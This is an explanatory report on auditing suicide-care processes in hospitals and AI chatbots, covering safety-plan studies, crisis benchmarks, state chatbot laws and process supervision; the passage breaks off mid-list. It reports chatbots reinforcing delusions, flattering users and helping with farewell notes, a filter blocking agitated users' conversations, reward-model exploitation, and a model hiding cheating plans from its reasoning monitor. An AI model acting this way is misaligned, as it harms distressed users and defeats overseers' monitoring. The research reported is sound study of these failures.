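Clinicians used to ask suicidal patients to agree to a "no-suicide contract", a promise not to harm themselves and to seek help in a crisis. Signed contracts are easy to audit, but *Safety Planning*, a paper on discharge from psychiatric wards, reports no evidence that they reduced suicidal behaviour. It warns that patients might hide their thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. Stanley told HCPLive that patients thought the contracts made the clinician or the institution feel better but did little for them.

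Safety plans have largely replaced these contracts and have better evidence behind them. Psychiatric News (2018) describes a study by Stanley and colleagues of 1,640 adults who came to nine American veterans' emergency departments in a suicidal crisis but did not need to be admitted to hospital. Five departments offered a safety plan and follow-up calls, and four gave their usual care. According to The Journalist's Resource, patients who got the plan and calls had about half the odds of suicidal behaviour over the next six months.

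The study was not a randomised trial, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it one. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the researchers identified the four comparison departments retrospectively, so their patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Patients who received the plan also received an average of 3.7 calls, and the study can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the plan.

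The veterans' health service soon adopted the programme everywhere, and *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* describes its rollout across 140 health care systems. None of these systems has to find out whether a particular plan prevented a particular attempt. Researchers measure outcomes once, in a study large enough to show an effect, and hospitals apply the result to many cases. Outcomes still determine which steps belong in the standard, but an auditor can judge one clinician's work without waiting for them.

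The result applies elsewhere only if the steps and the patients are similar enough to those studied. *Safety Planning for Youth* cites a pooled estimate that safety planning reduces suicidal behaviour in adults by 43%, but finds the evidence for young people in emergency departments much more limited.

A randomised trial, *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025), strengthens the case for adults. The researchers recruited 800 people at high risk of suicide in two American jails and followed the 655 who were released. Everyone received monitoring and emergency referral, and about half also received a safety plan and telephone calls. Over a year, that group had 42% fewer suicide events than the rest, a measure that combines attempts, preparations, related hospital stays and deaths.

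However, about 55% of the safety-plan group had at least one event, compared with 53% of the others. The overall difference in events came from people who had many. Only 3.5% of the safety-plan group had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the others. The plan apparently made repeated crises less frequent for these very troubled patients, but didn't make them more likely to get through the year without one. The trial was too small to show an effect on deaths.

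Weinstock and colleagues also tested whether the plan worked because it got people into treatment, helped them cope better with suicidal urges or made them feel that they belonged. None of these explained much of the effect. Until someone finds out which parts matter, a hospital that shortens the plan risks removing one that does.

### Results from whole health systems

Researchers have also tested packages that begin by finding the patients who need a safety plan. In *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care*, Richards, Cruz and colleagues (2024) studied 19 primary care sites in Washington State that introduced such a package on randomly assigned dates. Patients answered two questions about depression each year. Those with worrying answers completed a longer questionnaire, and those who reported frequent suicidal thoughts answered further questions about suicide plans and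 intent. A social worker or other trained colleague was then supposed to write a safety plan the same day with anyone who reported either.

The study covered 333,593 patients. Suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit, including fatal ones, fell 25%, from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.4 to 2.6 per 10,000, so the true effect could be small.

Safety plans alone probably did not cause the whole reduction. The clinics documented only 5.5 more plans per 10,000 patients, but there were 1.5 fewer attempts per 10,000. If the plans explained the whole difference, about one attempt was prevented for every four extra plans, so at least 27% of the patients who received those plans would have attempted suicide within 90 days without one. That is more than twice the rate after the 0.5% of visits with the highest predicted risk in Simon's model. At the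 low end of the confidence interval, the figure would be a more believable 7%.

The original trial was about alcohol, and the clinics introduced care for alcohol and drug use at the same time, so Richards and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the two programmes. The clinics wrote more plans because they identified more patients who needed one, not because staff became more likely to write a plan for each such patient. The researchers searched clinical notes for phrases from the plan's template and found plans for about 55% of patients who reported intent or planning, both before and after the change.

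*Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates* (Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar package in outpatient mental health care. Zero Suicide is a programme in which a health system screens patients, assesses those who screen positive, and offers treatment, safety plans and advice on limiting access to lethal means. Four large American systems introduced it between 2016 and 2019. The researchers used an interrupted time series design, comparing the trend in each system's monthly suicide attempt rates before and after the programme began.

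| Health system | Start | Change in trend, attempts per 100,000 patients per month | Suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2017 | −0.69 | No clear change |
| B | April 2019 | −0.65 | Downward trend |
| C | April 2017 | −0.13 | Downward trend |
| D | October 2016 | +0.23 (could be chance) | No clear change |

The results are encouraging but uneven. System B contributed only nine months of data after its start, so it has just three quarterly figures for deaths. In System D, attempts seem to have been falling before the programme and levelling off afterwards, with a median rate of 35.0 before and 34.3 after. Ahmedani and colleagues call this a "sustained lower" rate, which is more favourable than the figures support. They suggest that D's slower introduction of the programme may explain the result.

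Each system chose its own starting date, so anything else that changed around that time could have affected the trend. The researchers considered using the systems as controls for one another, but the systems' earlier trends were too different. Richards and colleagues have the stronger design because each clinic's starting date was random.

Two other systems had adopted Zero Suicide by the start of the study period, and their suicide attempt rates were low or falling. Those rates are weak evidence that the programme was responsible, because there are no figures from before the systems adopted it.

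### Screening every patient

American health bodies differ on whom to screen for suicide risk. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires screening for patients with behavioural health conditions and recommends it for all patients, according to Ahmedani and colleagues. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive care, does not recommend screening in primary care because in 2023 it judged the evidence insufficient to weigh the benefits against the harms.

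The two bodies' rules mostly cover different patients, so they disagree less than they seem to. The Task Force also recommends screening adults for depression, and common depression questionnaires ask about suicidal thoughts. In the Washington clinics, staff used depression screening to find the patients who needed a safety plan.

Parkland Health, a large health system in Dallas that serves many uninsured patients, began screening all patients for suicide risk in 2015. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) reports on 5.2 million visits and hospital stays over ten years. Staff identified risk in 0.7% of these encounters before the change and 3.5% afterwards. In outpatient clinics, the share rose from 0.04% to 1.6%. Some of the increase may have come from repeat visits and the closure of a nearby psychiatric facility. The rate stayed below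 1% among Spanish-speaking patients, so the screening may work poorly for them.

Parkland's figures show that a busy public system can screen everyone, but they don't measure whether patients benefited. In an earlier trial in eight emergency departments, universal screening alone did not reduce suicide attempts, according to AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality. When the departments added safety planning and telephone calls, patients made 30% fewer attempts than under usual care, according to Brown University (2017), whose researchers led the trial.

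Screening also creates work. If half of Parkland's 5.2 million encounters came after the change, staff went from identifying about 10 cases a day to about 50. A hospital has little reason to look for the extra 40 if it cannot respond to them.

### Forms filled in without care

A tired clinician can fake any step that an auditor can check. A parent who advised NHS England said that their son's risk assessment consisted of three crude questions from a checklist. It rated him low risk, and he killed himself the next day. If a hospital replaced the checklist with a safety-plan template, staff could fill that in just as mechanically.

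Studies in ordinary clinics already include careless work. The staff in Washington were not specially selected, and some of their plans were surely perfunctory, yet suicide attempts still fell. This evidence is less reassuring once inspectors start counting plans, because staff then have a reason to produce more plans without spending more time on them.

A better safeguard is to check quality directly in a sample of cases. In the jail trial, two experts rated 33 of the 797 sessions, with an average score of 17 out of 22. Reviewing a sample this size is practical, but the sample should be random, and these raters had invented the safety plan they were judging. NHS England also tells services to monitor patients' experiences, and patients can report whether the clinician wrote the plan with them or simply handed it over.

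Auditors should also follow patients through the whole sequence, since many can miss out on help even when the rate for each step looks respectable. In the systems that adopted Zero Suicide, 73% of visits included screening, 77% of patients who screened positive received an assessment, and 82% of those whose assessment found a risk received a safety plan or advice about access to lethal means. If each step missed patients at random and each patient had one visit, 46% of those who needed a plan or advice would have received it.

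### Spreading care thinly

Whiting and Fazel raise the other main objection, which is that services have to ration care. Giving everyone the same care could leave each patient with too little.

Supporters reply that the standard requires assessing everyone, not giving everyone the same treatment. A man who drinks gets help with drinking, and someone else may need protection from a violent partner. NICE's committee expects costs to fall eventually as patients get the right care sooner, but it did no economic analysis. Need alone also doesn't determine who gets therapy first when there are too few places.

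Helping everyone a little can also prevent as much harm as helping a few people a lot. Suppose 160 of a hospital's 1,000 self-harm patients will harm themselves again within a year. The hospital can give 100 patients an intensive programme, which stops a quarter of those who would otherwise harm themselves again. Or it can give all 1,000 a safety plan and follow-up calls, which stop a tenth. The plan and calls help 16 people avoid further self-harm. The intensive programme also helps about 16 if the hospital chooses the 100 patients with a tool as good as the best current ones, which would have a PPV of 66%. If it relies on clinicians' ratings, with a PPV of about 28%, the programme helps only about seven.

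These figures are invented. Concentrating care would be the better choice if the programme stopped half of repeat self-harm and the hospital had a good prediction tool. The cheaper policy also has to include everything that made it work in the studies. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review, found that safety plans seem to work better when combined with follow-up calls and other care. A hospital that drops the calls to save money can no longer rely on Stanley's results.

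## Process standards for AI systems

A chatbot cannot telephone a patient two days later, but it can take several other steps in a clinical standard, such as asking directly about suicide and helping someone reach another person. Developers can therefore check its conduct much as an auditor checks a hospital's records. If a user writes that they have lost their job, no longer sleep, and think their family would be better off without them, a reviewer can check from the conversation alone whether the chatbot recognized that the user might be suicidal, asked about it, avoided encouraging suicide and suggested human help. The reviewer does not need to know what happened to the user afterwards.

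In some ways, chatbots are easier to audit than clinicians. A transcript contains every word of a chatbot's answers, whereas a nurse may ask a question and forget to write it down. A developer can also send the same messages to one chatbot a hundred times, or to 25 different chatbots, and compare the replies.

### The parts of a conduct test

Experimenting on people in crisis would be dangerous, so most tests use simulated users. In some tests, clinicians write the user's messages in advance and every chatbot receives the same ones. In others, a second language model plays a character with a given history and level of risk. The character can react to what the chatbot says, but no two chatbots have exactly the same conversation.

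The testers also write a list of required and forbidden behaviours. Each item should describe a single behaviour that a judge can mark yes or no. "Asks whether the user is thinking about suicide" is a better item than "is supportive", which depends too much on the judge's opinion. Some tests apply one list to every conversation, and others have a clinician write a separate list for each. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark made with more than 80 licensed experts, criticises most earlier tests for concentrating on emergencies and using broad, preset criteria.

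A judge then reads each conversation and decides which items the chatbot met. The judge is usually a language model, because the larger tests produce tens of thousands of conversations. Finally, clinicians grade a sample of the conversations, and the testers compare the two sets of grades. Close agreement shows that the judge applies the list as clinicians would, but it doesn't show that the list is right.

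### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of this kind in August 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, many of them meant as difficult cases. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, with 77 variants of models that eight developers had released since May 2024.

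Automated judges graded the models on 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory, such as helping with a story about suicide when the details suggest the user is writing about themselves. Separating the two groups lets readers give less weight to behaviours whose harm nobody has yet established.

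The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This comparison uses the versions sold to programmers because the older models are no longer available in the consumer apps. Extra safeguards in those apps may have changed the older models' behaviour. Transluce also tested current models in the apps and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources.

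Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. When asked for help with a farewell note, for example, it sometimes focused on writing a good one. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a single reply increasingly combines helpful and harmful behaviour, such as urging the user to seek support and then providing what they asked for. A test that only checked for a hotline number would pass such a reply.

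### DistressBench

Two months later, Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, published its own test in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 718 conversations whose user messages came from licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. Most have three user messages, and the rest have one. Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, which a language model drafted from the clinician's notes. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

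The clinicians also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Three language models judge each criterion, and the majority decides. To check them, three clinicians graded replies from 75 of the conversations. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.73 between the panel and an individual clinician, compared with 0.64 between two clinicians. This comparison favors the panel because its verdict is a majority vote. Some of the judges came from companies whose models were in the test, but a panel with entirely different judges ranked the tested models almost identically.

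The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%. The clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote, so their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not that a clinician who hadn't seen them would write one that does. The table gives the share of weighted criteria that models met in each of the seven areas.

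| Area | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directing the user to resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were good at holding back but much worse at taking action. A test of whether they refuse dangerous requests would have missed this, because a bland, useless reply contains neither a refusal nor anything dangerous. The test would also have given full marks to one model that returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. That model's filter blocked 34% of the conversations in which a user became increasingly agitated, but under 1% of those about planning suicide.

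### What the 35% measures

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising that a user was in crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources, which might be a particular crisis service or safety step. This figure drew the most attention. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrongly reported that in about 35% of conversations the models recognised that a user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline.

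A model can easily miss at least one item when there are several. If it meets each of two criteria 80% of the time, independently, it will miss at least one in 36% of conversations. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations behind the 35.3% and found that only 5.5% offered no route to human help, while 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, models gave no route to help in about 2% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis, and gave none in the last reply in about 6%.

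Part of the difference comes from the judges grading only the chatbot's last reply, so a chatbot that gave a hotline number in its first reply and did not repeat it could fail. Rein and colleagues argue that a user needs the help in the reply they receive. That is reasonable for someone whose danger has increased, but a person who has just read the number may find the repetition cold.

The 35.3% also leaves out the almost one-third of conversations in which a model did not fully recognise the crisis. Some of these may not be failures, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding through its content. Recognition was the area where they agreed least often.

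### OpenAI's written standard

Developers can train a chatbot to follow a written standard as well as test it against one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes what the company then expected of ChatGPT. If a user expressed a wish to hurt themselves, ChatGPT was supposed to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer them towards help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. OpenAI admitted that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but break the rules after many messages.

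For the update that followed in October, OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired ways to respond. The company used them to train the model and to measure whether it complied. The table compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult test conversations. The last two columns show the reduction in answers that did not fully comply. For the tests, this reduction can be calculated from the compliance rates.

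| Subject | August compliance | October compliance | Fall in tests | Fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI also estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. But OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and built the automated grader that measured the result. The announcement describes the taxonomies only in general terms, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether an answer that meets the standard is good. The clinicians' reviews are more independent evidence and also favoured the new model, though they compared it with the older GPT-4o.

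In two of the three subjects, the model improved more in the tests than in live use. The tests contain unusually hard conversations, so the figures need not match. The company can also measure only the live conversations its systems detect. If a user hints at suicide and the detector misses it, the statistics will not include a poor reply.

### What the law requires

American states have begun to impose process standards on companion chatbots, broadly those that can sustain something like a relationship with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws from 12 states, all of which require a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia,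 Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties concerning suicide | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and referral | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | In force; annual reports begin in July 2027 | Published crisis protocol, referral, evidence-based measurement | Lawsuits by people whom a violation injured |
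| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed in September 2026 | Crisis protocol, risk assessments and independent audits for services that children use | Lawsuits by families, and attorney general's oversight |

Neither of the first two laws requires a company to predict suicide. Under New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the duty to refer begins when the chatbot detects that a user has expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* gives the penalties. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must maintain a crisis protocol to let a companion chatbot talk to users. Someone who sues under the California law must show that a violation injured them, and can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

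From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. The state will publish the figures, but they will be hard to interpret. A company may report twice as many referrals as a rival because its users are in more distress, because its detector is better, or because its chatbot gives out a hotline number too readily, such as whenever a user mentions a funeral. A low count may look reassuring even if the detector misses most suicidal users. The reports will not include what happened after a referral.

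SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them. Hawaii has a similar requirement. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, objects that no accurate and widely validated method exists for predicting who intends to harm themselves outside clinical settings. But measuring suicidal thoughts is easier than predicting attempts, because people can be asked about thoughts they have now. An operator could give consenting users an established questionnaire and check how often its detector agrees with their answers.

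Such a check would still have problems. In one test Hanson describes, a chatbot took a user's remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The company would also have to infer a user's mental health from private messages, and states such as Washington restrict the use of inferred health data.

California has since gone further for children with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), companies must take measures against emotional dependence and limit children's use to two hours a day by default. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat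 of self-harm. California laws normally take effect the January after the governor signs them, so companies would have to comply from 2027 at the earliest.

The parental alerts bring back some of the problems of prediction. The operator has to choose how strong a sign must be to count as a threat, and a low threshold will produce many false alarms. Even a correct alert may harm a teenager whose parents are part of the problem.

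The audits in the California Legislature's *SB 1119* are closer to a hospital's process audits. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors, says auditors will submit their findings to the attorney general. A version of the bill from before the last amendments defines an audit as an assessment of a company's "internal controls, processes, and systems". An auditor could therefore approve a company that has a sound protocol and follows it, without knowing whether the protocol helps anyone.

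More rules are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year and covers bills in Congress.

### Process supervision in machine learning

AI researchers developed a similar idea to improve reasoning. When a model works on a mathematics problem, outcome supervision rewards it for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each correct step. If the model guesses correctly or makes two errors that cancel out, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the bad steps.

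In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school-level problems. Both methods produced about the same share of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But sound reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.4% of those from their best system had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

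Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions that a model had written, and the researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct scores only 60%, so a long solution needs very reliable steps to score well. The researchers then had a model attempt each problem many times and kept the attempt with the highest score. That attempt was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when a reward model trained only on final answers made the selection.

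Labelling so many steps is expensive, so researchers soon automated it. In a common method, a model continues from a step many times, and the step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. Zhenru Zhang and colleagues found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that such labels worked less well than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. One reason is that a model can recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The method also needs a known right answer, which nobody has in the case of a suicidal user.

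DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) mainly by rewarding final answers, and listed process supervision among its unsuccessful attempts. It reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to check, and that the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Interest in process supervision has continued for tasks where a correct final answer is not enough. For DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from later in 2025 that writes proofs, DeepSeek trained a second model to look for gaps in the proofs.

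Rewarding steps that look good can also teach a model to hide bad ones. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer showed the plan.

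### When nobody knows the right steps

Anyone who knows the rules can check whether a step in a proof is valid, regardless of the final answer. Asking directly about suicide is a good rule because evidence from many patients supports it, but nothing in a single conversation can show whether the question helped that person. A user may die even if a chatbot takes every recommended step, and something no guideline recommends, such as an odd joke, might keep someone talking until morning.

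Experts can't supply reliable step labels either. Rein and colleagues had clinicians label the safety of each of the chatbot's turns, hoping to measure how its conduct changed during a conversation. The clinicians' agreement (kappa) was about 0.03, hardly better than chance, and the researchers abandoned the measurement. Agreement on the same conversations was 0.64 when clinicians checked the last reply against written criteria. The criteria seem to have made the difference, but they only specify what to look for, and somebody still has to find out whether those things help.

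In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested another way to grade steps. An overseer rewards each action according to how promising it looks, and training ignores the action's later consequences. In their experiments, this stopped models from learning tricks that raise reward only after several steps. However, the model can be only as far-sighted as the overseer. For a suicidal user, approval would depend on an expert's forecast of which reply will help in the end.

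Process supervision for a chatbot needs steps that studies have already linked to outcomes. Clinical research has identified a few, such as a safety plan combined with follow-up calls, but clinicians carried out those steps in the studies. A safety plan may not work as well when a chatbot writes it and no one makes the follow-up calls.

### Passing the list and still doing harm

A score that adds up weights lets good conduct compensate for bad. In DistressBench, the weights for a typical conversation add up to 120, and no criterion can count for more than 20. A chatbot that failed the most important criterion and met all the others could score 100 out of 120, or 83%, which is better than the median model. The easy remedy is to make some criteria absolute, so that a reply that encourages suicide fails regardless of what else it contains. VERA-MH already does something similar within each of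 its dimensions.

Longer replies to the same DistressBench conversation also tended to score higher, because they have room to meet more of the criteria on the list. The leading model's replies had a median of 747 words, against 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space. But someone in a panic may not read 747 words, and criteria about content don't measure that. Rein and colleagues found only a weak connection between their scores and clinicians' overall judgements of a reply, and caution against treating a score as a measure of the care a model delivers.

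Some harms don't appear in any single reply. Most lists include warmth, but over hundreds of messages it can make a user depend on the chatbot or trust it when it agrees with a delusion. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make a Gemini model behave badly. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or excessive agreement, and ten involved emotional dependence. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, these counts don't estimate how often failures normally occur, but they do show that a chatbot can fail in ways that a three-message test cannot detect.

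Training on the list makes all these gaps more serious, because the model learns to satisfy only the listed items. Scale AI keeps half of its conversations private for this reason and does not license the rest for training. Developers could also have clinicians read a random sample of whole conversations without a list and add an item whenever they find a harm that the list missed.

### Simulated and real users

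Clinicians and models that play distressed users may make their hints too clear or their replies too cooperative. DistressBench's users also follow a script, so they can't become angry or stop answering after a poor reply. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. If simulated users are more explicit than real ones, test scores will be too high.

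OpenAI and Anthropic analysed real conversations and gave Transluce anonymised descriptions of how people talk about mental health, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these descriptions to make its characters more lifelike, which made it partly dependent on two of the companies it was grading. It has published the template for its agreements with them, along with its transcripts and results, so that others can look for signs of influence.

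Even lifelike simulated users don't give realistic failure rates when testers choose them to be difficult. A model that fails in 10% of these conversations might fail far less often with ordinary users. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model faces the same simulated users. If one model encourages delusions ten times as often as another, the difference probably isn't due to how those users were played. Researchers can also test models on real conversations donated by users, though the people who donate may be unusual, and users who have died can't donate theirs.

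### Whether a referral helps

Nearly every list and law requires a referral to a crisis line, so it matters whether referrals work. Madelyn Gould and colleagues followed more than 1,000 suicidal callers to American crisis lines in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007). Callers became less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness continued to fall over the following weeks. But the study had no comparison group, and people who call at their worst moment often feel better later anyway. Adam Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (2020) and concluded that high-quality evidence was lacking.

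For a referral to help, the user also has to contact the service. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski, a suicide researcher at the American service Crisis Text Line, is unsure who follows up on a chatbot's referral and whether the handover works. If only one user in twenty contacts the service, a chatbot can have a perfect referral score even though 95% of its users got only a telephone number from the referral.

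People usually defend crisis-line referrals by saying they take almost no effort and put some people in touch with a human who can do more than a chatbot. That is a reason to include a referral, but not to treat it as sufficient or to end the conversation once the number is on the screen. Oregon's law requires companies to provide "additional intervention" guided by clinical best practice when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Companies could also run a trial comparing different referrals, such as a number on its own and an offer to help write the first text message.

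### Who writes the list

Experts disagree about what makes a good reply, so a written list of criteria will reflect the views of whoever wrote it. The language model that drafted DistressBench's criteria was instructed to cover seven fixed areas, so every conversation has a criterion about safety disclaimers, whether or not the clinician would have thought of one. Most models rarely met this criterion. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that it appears in every conversation because of how they designed the test, and that this is not a clinical finding.

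Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion on the clinicians' list, next to a reply that met it, and asked which was better. The models usually chose their own. When shown the criterion, they nearly always identified the reply that met it. For 85% of the weight they had lost, the models could apply the criterion but didn't favour the reply that met it. The gap between the models' replies and the clinicians' criteria may therefore come more from different standards than from a lack of ability. This doesn't show that the models' standard is as good as the clinicians', and a model's preference for its own answer is poor evidence of quality. But greater capability alone won't close the gap if developers have trained the models to a different standard.

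Companies have an interest in process standards that are easy to meet. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. A company that can't weaken a particular requirement may still be able to get its products exempted from all of them.

Open drafting is a partial answer. Spring Health (2026) invited public comments on a new VERA-MH rubric about harm from other people, which lets outside clinicians and former patients object before the list is final but doesn't oblige the company to accept their proposals. A regulator or professional body could instead maintain the list and publish the evidence for each item, as guideline committees do in medicine. Items with good evidence could be compulsory. Where experts disagree and nobody has measured the effect,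 as with AI reminders, the regulator could allow either practice if companies help test which is better.

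## What a human reviewer can add

Many hospitals and lawmakers want a person to review an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Suppose an AI estimates that an emergency patient has a 3% risk of attempting suicide within 90 days, and a psychiatrist may overrule this estimate. Psychiatrists forecast suicide attempts poorly, so overruling the estimate could easily make it less accurate.

The psychiatrist could still help by providing facts that the AI lacks, deciding how much risk justifies a particular kind of help, checking that staff followed the right procedure, or taking responsibility towards the patient. Of these, only new facts can make the forecast more accurate.

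### Broken legs, real and imagined

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared experts with statistical rules, also gave the best-known reason for letting a person overrule such a rule. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he broke his leg this morning and is in a cast up to his hip. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so you should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

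Anyone can confirm a broken leg, and its effect is strong enough to predict without data. In suicide care, a similar case might be a patient's husband phoning the hospital to say he has found a farewell letter dated tomorrow. Most facts that strike a clinician as special, such as a patient's lack of eye contact or odd calm, are much weaker evidence. The formula may also have counted some of them indirectly. For example, a divorce may have led to a diagnosis of depression and a prescription that the formula already includes.

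Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians find too many exceptions to statistical predictions. Every patient is unusual in some way, and clinicians rarely learn which of their exceptions were justified. They may also fear blame for a death more than for a false alarm.

A reviewer who overrules a tool because of a "broken leg", a decisive fact the tool missed, can lose more correct answers to imaginary broken legs than real ones gain. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of 1,000 cases. The reviewer spots real broken legs in ten of the cases the tool gets wrong, and overruling it there gains ten correct answers. But the reviewer also sees imaginary ones in 30 ordinary cases. Overruling the tool in those spoils about 24 right answers and corrects about six wrong ones, so the final total is about eight fewer correct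 answers than the tool alone would give. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overruling helps only in cases where the tool is wrong more than half the time.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States in *Risk Assessment Overrides*. Probation officers scored each person on 15 predictors, and a tool turned the total into one of four risk levels. The officers could change the level with a supervisor's approval. They changed it for 10.6% of people, nearly always to a higher one, and the changed levels predicted rearrest within two years less well than the original ones.

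Some of these changes were not meant to improve the forecast. About 45% came under a policy on people convicted of sex offences, whom officers may want to watch closely because another offence, even if unlikely, would be so serious. Rearrest rates can't show that this is a mistake. But Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier study of 58,524 assessments, which found that when officers changed a person's level, that person's rearrest rate was similar to that of others at the same original level. We would expect this if the officers had added no information, although closer supervision could also have prevented some offences.

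In Ontario, officers overruled a similar tool in 15.4% of cases and raised the risk level in 94.1% of those, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. The adjusted levels again generally predicted less well. In another Canadian study, officers lowered more levels than they raised and prediction still got worse, so excessive caution doesn't fully explain the decline.

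### A test for what experts know

An expert may know something useful and still predict badly, so comparing the expert's accuracy with a tool's cannot show whether the expert has anything to add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can. It has four steps:

1. Collect past cases that include the facts available to the algorithm, the expert's prediction and the outcome.
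2. Pair up cases in which the algorithm's facts are the same, or as close as possible. If they are identical, the algorithm has to give both cases the same prediction.
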